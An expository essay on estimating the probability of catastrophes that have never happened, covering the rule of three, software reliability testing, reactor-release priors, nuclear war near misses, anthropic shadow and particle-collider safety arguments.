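If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a severe reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is about three divided by the number of people. If the risk were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no severe reactions. The lower limit is zero, because a perfectly safe drug would have given the same result.

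If each year since 1945 is a trial, the upper limit for nuclear war between nuclear powers is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 98%. The record is barely consistent with that rate, and it is also consistent with a risk of almost zero. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years without a war would be 44%. The limit should be slightly higher, because only one country had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

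### Testing software for a billion hours

The rule of three is a serious problem for engineers who have to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Critical equipment on airliners is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that supports this requirement. A system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate this rate, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine.

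In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure on one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether fixing faults as engineers find them would shorten the wait. They took six test programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed faults, and extended the trend to the required level. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about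 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what a tester should believe about the future. If the tester starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To be 95% sure of another 1,000, the tester would need 19,000 hours without a failure. Someone who starts out more confident can end up more confident, but testing adds little. If the goal is an even chance of lasting a million hours and there is time to test for only 1,000, the tester must already believe before testing that the chance is nearly even.

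A developer's good reputation isn't enough evidence either. By a similar calculation, if a company has built n systems and all of them met the requirement, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far too low for an airliner.

The software may still be good. Some complex software has proved extremely reliable, but people learned this by running many copies for years. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote accepted that no method could establish such low failure rates in advance, and relied on good development practice instead.

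In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their earlier main conclusion was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about such tests was whether the test set-up could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor designed about 20 years earlier.

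Doubts about the tests can make a perfect record less convincing as it grows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. As the successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the software is excellent, but it can also mean that the tests are too alike to reveal its faults, as they would be if the same input were run a million times.

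Driverless cars have a similar problem. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the reliability of machine-learning components, calls it impractical to prove safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone. Testing for ordinary fatal crashes takes fewer miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A large fleet can cover that distance, but only once the cars are already on the road, and a major software update makes the earlier miles less relevant.

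### When the count is zero

When no events have occurred, an estimate of their rate depends heavily on the prior. American reactors had operated for about 3,840 reactor-years by the end of 2013 without a large early release, meaning a large escape of radioactivity before people nearby could evacuate. Siu and colleagues use this record to estimate an average rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 50,000.

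The bottom of the range depends almost entirely on where the analysts cut off the prior. The prior treats each tenfold step in the rate as equally likely. Those steps continue downward without end, so the analysts had to set a lowest rate, and they chose 10⁻⁹. The record can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁷, because nobody would expect a release in 3,840 reactor-years at either rate, so the bottom of the range stays just above the cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 10⁻¹² would lower the bottom to about 3 × 10⁻¹², though the mean would fall only to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

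Siu and colleagues tried two other priors. Raju's flat prior, added to the table for comparison, gives the same upper limit as the rule of three.

| Prior | Mean rate per reactor-year | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (flat) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard compromise | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every tenfold step equally likely, down to 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
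| Prior centred on 10⁻⁵, from past risk assessments | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

All four means come from the same data, yet the highest is 28 times the lowest. The lowest comes mostly from earlier risk assessments, so it can't be used to check them independently. The average rate in recent assessments is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which implies 0.015 expected releases over the whole American record. We would therefore expect to see no releases if that figure is right, but also if it is ten times too low. Siu and colleagues present their results only as illustrations, and advise anyone who needs such an estimate for a decision to build a prior from what experts know.

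### Near misses

Near misses can help us estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails. But if the coin teetered on its edge before falling, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that is a reason to think heads is fairly likely.

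Hellman's example from engineering is the Concorde, which had no passenger deaths in a crash until July 2000. That month, a tyre hit debris and burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before then, Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Anyone who had counted these events could have seen the danger, although hindsight makes it easier to know which events to count. A review of the Concorde's engines two years before the crash had found 152 problems, 55 of them "significant risks", but none of these caused the crash.

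The NRC has studied reactor near misses since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take a real event, set the equipment that failed to "failed" in their model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails one time in 100, the event carried a 1% chance of core damage. Twenty such events in 4,000 reactor-years would add up to 0.2 expected accidents, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, even if no core had been damaged.

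The 1% is the weak point, because it comes from a model like those used in ordinary risk assessments. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 11%. Near misses show how often the early steps of an accident happen, but not how likely the last steps are.

Near misses can still reveal a path to disaster that nobody has taken seriously. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island would make eighteen months later. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators recognized the problem in time.

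### Estimates from nuclear near misses

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Turning such incidents into a probability takes a lot of judgment. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an order from an American general because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed, because one of the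 two generals thought the risk worth taking.

Hellman's overall estimate is that the risk of a major nuclear war is about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. A risk of 10% a year seems too high to Hellman, because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding such a war for the 66 years from 1955, when both sides had large arsenals, to the time of writing. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low, because the world could then expect to go about 1,000 years without one. At the past rate of one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, 1,000 years would bring about 15, and Hellman doubts that the world would survive them all.

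The lower limit depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. If one such crisis happens every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8% from these crises, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. If Bundy was right, the world would have an 86% chance of surviving 15 such crises, and Hellman's argument against 0.1% would fail. Evidence that came out later, including the nuclear torpedo, suggests that Bundy's estimate was too low, but we can't tell by how much.

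Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, focused on one path to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. They had data for the early steps. Between 1977 and 1983, American warning systems produced 43 to 255 low-level alarms a year that officers had to evaluate, and in some years two alarms reached the next level. They had effectively no cases of the last steps, in which officers declare an attack and a leader orders a launch, so they started from a flat prior for the probability of each step.

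With a flat prior, if n alarms have occurred and none has escalated, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2). If there has been one serious alarm a year for 40 years and none has escalated, the estimated chance per alarm is 1/42, so the expected rate of escalation is 2.4% a year. If there had been only one alarm every ten years, the chance per alarm would be 1/6 and the rate 1.7% a year. A tenth as many alarms lowers the estimated rate by only 30%, because fewer alarms also mean less evidence that people handle them safely. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their results.

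The model's median estimate is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the range is 0.001% to 5%. The range of 0.001% to 7% that Rowe and Beard cite combines the lower end of the second range with the upper end of the first. The upper ends are high partly because, under the flat prior, a 90% chance of launching is as plausible as a 1% chance. But the model leaves out deliberate attacks and many other ways for a war to start.

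People also disagree about what a near miss shows. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that individual decisions, often in disobedience of protocol, have prevented nuclear use on several occasions. This may have been luck that will run out, or it may show that people tend to hold back when the stakes are this high. If they do, each near miss is partly evidence of a working safeguard. Shuttle managers reasoned in a similar way when they wrongly took safe returns as proof that damaged seals were acceptable, but such reasoning isn't always wrong. There is better evidence for a safeguard that has worked in 20 independent emergencies than for one that has never been needed. The nuclear emergencies, however, were few and very different from one another, which makes it difficult to draw the same conclusion from them.

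### From small events to large ones

Another way to estimate the rate of unseen catastrophes is to extend the pattern of smaller events. This works best for asteroids. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to about 300 fireballs that American satellites had recorded, most of them from objects one to ten metres across. The number of objects larger than D metres that hit the Earth each year was about

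37 ÷ D^2.7

Extrapolating this to asteroids a kilometre across gives one impact in about 3.4 million years. The rate estimated from counts of asteroids is about one in 600,000 years. The extrapolation is therefore wrong by a factor of about six, which isn't bad for a hundredfold jump in size, but researchers know this only because they can check it against the counts.

Estimates of asteroid risk are well supported because astronomers can find large asteroids and calculate their paths before they hit the Earth. An average of one impact every 600,000 years gives a chance of 1 in 6,000 per century. None of the known large asteroids is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the remaining risk comes from the 5% not yet discovered. This lowers the chance to the 1 in 120,000 given earlier. Craters on the Earth and the Moon provide another check on the estimate.

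The case for extrapolating from smaller events is much weaker for terrorism. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a power law that researchers had fitted to over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The power law holds across about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it by another seven. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

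The largest catastrophes may also have different causes from smaller ones. A large asteroid is much like a small one, but an attack that killed billions would probably need a weapon that no terrorist has used, such as an engineered disease. We can learn little from the frequency of bombings about how soon somebody will build one. Titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit such a curve, and that a curve based on current systems would not account for the future systems that people worry about.

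### Has war become rarer?

Wars also have a heavy tail, so it is hard to tell whether the relative peace since 1945 is a trend. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace", and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it is part of a long decline in violence.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the relative peace since 1945 is a trend, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, those with at least ten times as many battle deaths were only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset simulated many histories in which the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes stayed constant. Periods as quiet as the one since 1945 were common in these histories, as were periods as violent as 1914–1945. The peace would have to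 last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

Clauset's test takes this long to detect a change in risk because large wars are rare even when the risk stays the same. For the same reason, its failure to detect a change so far is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the risk of a large war had halved in 1945, we would not expect the test to have detected it yet.

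Other researchers have found signs of a decline in similar data. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) modelled wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely around 1950. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel (2020) found stronger evidence of a change when they measured battle deaths relative to world population, and also when they moved the dividing line between periods from 1945 to 1950.

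Both choices are debatable. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating an average person's risk of dying in a war, but less clearly for judging whether states have become more peaceful. With the dividing line at 1950, the start of the Korean War falls before or after it depending on the exact rule, and there are so few large wars that one can change the result. Cunen and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the date, so this problem affects their result less. All of these datasets end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has killed well over 100,000 soldiers.

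Even a real decline in war wouldn't show how likely nuclear war is. Nuclear deterrence is one of the proposed causes of the long peace. If it works by making leaders afraid to fight, it may prevent many ordinary wars while creating a small chance of a far worse one. Several more decades of peace would be as consistent with that explanation as with Pinker's.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

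For natural hazards, the record without a catastrophe is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−200,000μ). That chance is 10% at a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, and less than one in a million at 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

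This is the rule of three with a 10% threshold instead of 5%. The lower figure given earlier, 1 in 870,000, comes from applying the rule to the roughly two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed. That step is less secure because several species of the genus died out, including the Neanderthals, so the survival of the genus doesn't show that any one species was safe. The limit also covers only extinction, since a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not have interrupted the survival record.

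A more basic limitation is that the record covers only dangers that early humans faced, so, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say, it offers no such assurance about nuclear or biological war. For asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, though, the bound is strong, because the record is thousands of times longer than the century people usually ask about. The bound also agrees with other evidence, such as how long mammal species typically last.

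### Only survivors can count

Only survivors can examine a record of survival, and the bias this causes is called *observation selection*. For example, if humanity had gone extinct 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to discover it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 50% chance of suffering some catastrophe in a given period. Intelligent life later appears on all 500 that escape, but on only 50 of the 500 that are hit. Of the 550 planets with somebody to study the past, 50 have the catastrophe in their record, or 9%. Their inhabitants would therefore tend to underestimate the true chance of 50%. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers appear despite it, the share of observers who find it in their past is

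PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, this share also approaches zero, however large P is. They call the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*. It should be strongest for the largest and most recent events, since life has had more time to recover from older catastrophes. Beard and colleagues report that Manheim considers such effects a source of significant uncertainty about natural pandemics.

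Some evidence is less biased by the fact that we had to survive to observe it. An impact on the Moon doesn't stop anyone from evolving on the Earth, so lunar craters give a fairer count of large asteroids. To reduce the same bias, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005) to estimate how often events destroy whole planets. If such events were common in the universe, few places would escape for long, so most observers would live early in its history, on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than most planets of its kind. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Physicists have used the result in arguments about the safety of particle colliders. The calculation depends on estimates of when planets form,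 and on the assumption that observers elsewhere take about as long to evolve as we did.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias to correct. A simple case shows the appeal of this view. A woman is forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in six chambers, and someone spins the cylinder before each shot. She survives 20 shots. If the gun were loaded, she would have had only a 2.6% chance of surviving, so she should now be about 97% sure that it is empty. Her survival is evidence even though she could never have observed her own death.

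Defenders of the shadow can reply that the woman existed before the game began, whereas humanity exists only because its past was quiet enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether our existence counts as evidence. If it does, a clean record is evidence of a low rate of catastrophes, as in the roulette case, because a high rate would have made our existence less likely. If we should instead assume that observers exist somewhere and ask only what they would see, the record is no evidence about the rate of catastrophes that nobody survives, because all observers would see a clean record whatever the rate. Philosophers haven't agreed on which approach is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how observers arise and concluded that the bias was unlikely to affect their limits much.

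The dispute matters less for nuclear war since 1945. Many people alive today were born before the Cuban missile crisis, so they are in the same position as the woman with the gun. Even a very large war would probably leave survivors to record it. If it left half as many observers, a true chance of 50% would look like 33%. That error is much smaller than the uncertainty that remains after 81 years without a nuclear war.

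## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

When there is no record to check a calculated risk against, people have to rely on the calculation, which can contain mistakes. This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a serious mistake in the report is almost certainly higher.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences. They start from the fact that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Its authors can allow for weaknesses they know about, but not for a mistake they haven't noticed. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall probability, which includes the chance of such a mistake. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed,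 the rules of probability give

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report gives only this number, so the reader has to estimate the others.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. A reader who finds its argument solid might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then just under 10⁻⁹, and the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

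A smaller reported figure would hardly change the overall risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the chance of a black hole disaster at a particle collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With that figure and the same two doubts, the overall risk would still be one in a million, and it would stay the same even if the report called the catastrophe impossible.

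Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions in biomedicine to show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is reasonable. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. These figures are only a rough guide, because some retractions are for misconduct and a safety report on a collider gets far more checking than most biomedical papers.

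### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a *theory* of gravity, a *model* that applies it to particular bodies with particular positions and speeds, and a *calculation* that works out their paths. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

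P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. If these chances were 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument would have a 98.4% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt would come from the model.

Calculation errors are common even when people have good reason to be careful. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only with very large lists.

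The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of model failure. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out reactions in the bomb's lithium-7 that greatly increased the energy released. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

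Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a theory failure. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present state and got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age of about 4.5 billion years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. But in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry used the physics of the time to point out that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its deep interior than Kelvin had assumed. Some geophysicists now think this assumption was the bigger mistake, which would make the example more a failure of the model than of the theory.

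### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Most physicists thought that any strangelets would have a positive charge and so would repel nuclei, making them harmless on Earth.

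The usual reassurance is the *cosmic-ray argument*. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Earth, Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth have already matched the whole planned programme of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, about 100,000 times over. Collisions with the Sun have matched it about a billion times.

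But the argument has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Such collisions are rare, but some would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that later forms stars. If each collision had a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a strangelet, about one star in 1,000 would pick one up and explode over 10 billion years. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then have about 2.5 of these explosions every thousand years, in addition to about five ordinary supernovae,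 and astronomers would have noticed the difference. The chance per collision must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is over a million times the calculated bound, and they conclude that the chance of error easily overshadows the bound. But 0.3% is the chance of an error, not of a catastrophe. Errors contribute more risk than the bound only if the chance of disaster given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million. Many errors would not change the conclusion, because Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout.

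In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) points out a way the bound could fail. A strangelet might last between a millionth of a second and a million years. That could be long enough to destroy the Earth after a collision at RHIC, but too short for a strangelet made in space to end up in a star. The supernova record would then be no evidence of safety. Kent adds that a bound of 10⁻⁹ is justified only if we are at least that confident in its assumptions, and nobody had shown that we should be.

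### Mistakes about the mistakes

Physicists also misinterpreted their own results. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that their bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time, because 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year over 500 million years comes to 1. Over the planned ten years, the bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by the world's 6 billion people, that gives an upper limit of 120 expected deaths, though the real risk may well be zero. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

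Brookhaven's own safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the Moon's survival to bound the risk of a catastrophe. Its first version described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but a later version dropped the phrase after Kent objected. Kent guessed that the confusion came from the Moon argument, which rules out a near-certain catastrophe but hardly counts against a 1 in 10,000 risk. On the study's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. If the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

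Safety arguments based on the Earth's survival had a further flaw, which went unnoticed until 2005, when RHIC had been running for about five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that these arguments had overlooked observation selection. Using the ages of planets and stars instead, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues treat this as correcting a flawed safety case. But Dar and colleagues' bound doesn't seem to have had the flaw, since a distant star can explode without killing anyone on Earth.

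Tegmark and Bostrom's correction also needed revision. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, made two objections to it. The first was that the date when the Earth formed is no evidence about disasters that can destroy a planet only after it exists. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes, and rely on the formation date only for a collapse of the vacuum, which could wipe out a region of space before any planet formed there. Kent's second objection was that they assumed natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause a disaster, although on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven study supported a factor of only ten. Using that factor would weaken their bound to 10⁻¹⁰.

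Kent's 2003 paper about careless risk estimates also contained an error. One figure was twice what it should have been, and Kent corrected it in 2015 after a reader's query. The error did not affect the argument, but it had been in print for over ten years.

### Three arguments about black holes

The main worry about the LHC was that it might create microscopic black holes, which some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments for the collider's safety, but no probability of disaster, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Ord and colleagues group these arguments into three, each meant to hold if the ones before it fail.

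The first is that such a black hole should disappear almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes evaporate. Nobody has observed this, but physicists have derived it in several ways. Quantum theory also implies that anything made by colliding two particles can decay back into ordinary particles.

If black holes were stable after all, most would start out with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet the Earth and the Sun have survived. So the danger remains only if black holes can lose their charge without decaying. Physicists expect charge loss and decay to depend on very similar quantum effects, so it is hard to see how one could happen without the other.

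The third argument concerns how fast black holes would grow if they were both stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to threaten the Earth. If they affect gravity at larger distances, the black hole would grow faster, but then white dwarfs should not have survived. These stars have about the mass of the Sun in a volume about the size of the Earth, so they can stop even a fast black hole, which would then consume them thousands of times faster than it could consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano list eight that are heavy enough, old enough and not too magnetic for the test, though other astronomers have found a lower mass for one of them. The evidence from white dwarfs covers all distances above about 1.5 nanometres, so both parts of the argument apply between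 about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

They also chose cautious inputs. For example, they considered the case in which all high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which would produce far fewer black holes than protons would.

Layered arguments like these make the whole case much less likely to fail. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. They aren't fully independent, because they share some physics, but this dependence partly helps. If Hawking was wrong, black holes would probably also keep their charge, which makes the second argument stronger.

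The people who checked the arguments were less independent. Ellis, Mangano and three other physicists wrote the official review. They relied heavily on the black hole study, which Mangano had co-written, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of the five worked at CERN, which was building the LHC. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the risk exists, and Kent had made a similar suggestion for RHIC.

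### How unlikely would a disaster have to be?

Ord and colleagues then ask how small the doubts about the LHC would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. A probability p of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive is at least as bad, they argue, as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. If society would accept at most L deaths for the sake of the experiment, then

P(X|¬A)P(¬A) ≤ L ÷ 6.5 billion

Only the population is a real figure. For illustration, they set the limit L at 1,000 deaths and the chance of a flawed argument at 1 in 10,000, which they consider generous to the LHC. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. The table adds the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw from their first example, and a limit of ten deaths, about the most that Kent thought people would accept for RHIC.

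| Acceptable deaths (illustrative) | Chance that the argument is flawed (illustrative) | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if it is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00015% |

They thought it too bold to assume a chance below even 0.15% without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. CERN went ahead, and the LHC has been colliding protons since 2009. Its safe operation so far can't settle the dispute, because even if the risk were one in a million a year, we wouldn't expect a disaster by now.

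### Is the argument too strong?

The weakest part of the argument is P(X|¬A), the risk if the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that it is very hard to estimate, but reply that even crude values can change how we see a risk. That is true, but their result depends on the value chosen. In their first example, replacing the 1 in 1,000 with one in a billion would remove the thousandfold increase and leave the total at one in a billion.

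A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, so P(X|¬A) should be close to the risk we would have assumed without the report. For the LHC, that risk is low for reasons that a mistake in the white dwarf calculation wouldn't affect. A disaster would require the right kind of extra dimensions, and black holes that are stable and lose their charge. If we gave the extra dimensions a 1% chance and the other conditions together a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk would be 0.001%, low enough for three of the four rows in the table. A mistake in basic quantum theory would be more serious, because it could undermine several of these reasons at once.

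Ord and colleagues also seem to use "flawed" in two senses. They base P(¬A) on how often a paper contains any serious error, but judge P(X|¬A) as though the error left nothing else to rely on. If one layer of a three-layer argument fails, the other two still support the conclusion. All three could fail together, but that is much less likely than an error in one paper.

Another objection is that a flawed report might have overestimated the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that when the reported figure is extremely low, almost any other value will be higher. This answer works for best estimates but less well for upper limits, such as the one for RHIC. If the true risk is probably zero, the chance of disaster could be below the published limit even after allowing for mistakes.

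Some critics worry that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. This is convincing for pencils but harder to apply to a collider, where somebody has described a mechanism that is speculative but not absurd. Ord and colleagues give no rule for how plausible a mechanism has to be. Kent points out that research also has a small chance of leading to discoveries that save many lives, and that this chance may be far larger than the chance of a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets aside the worry about forbidding everything in the case of AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

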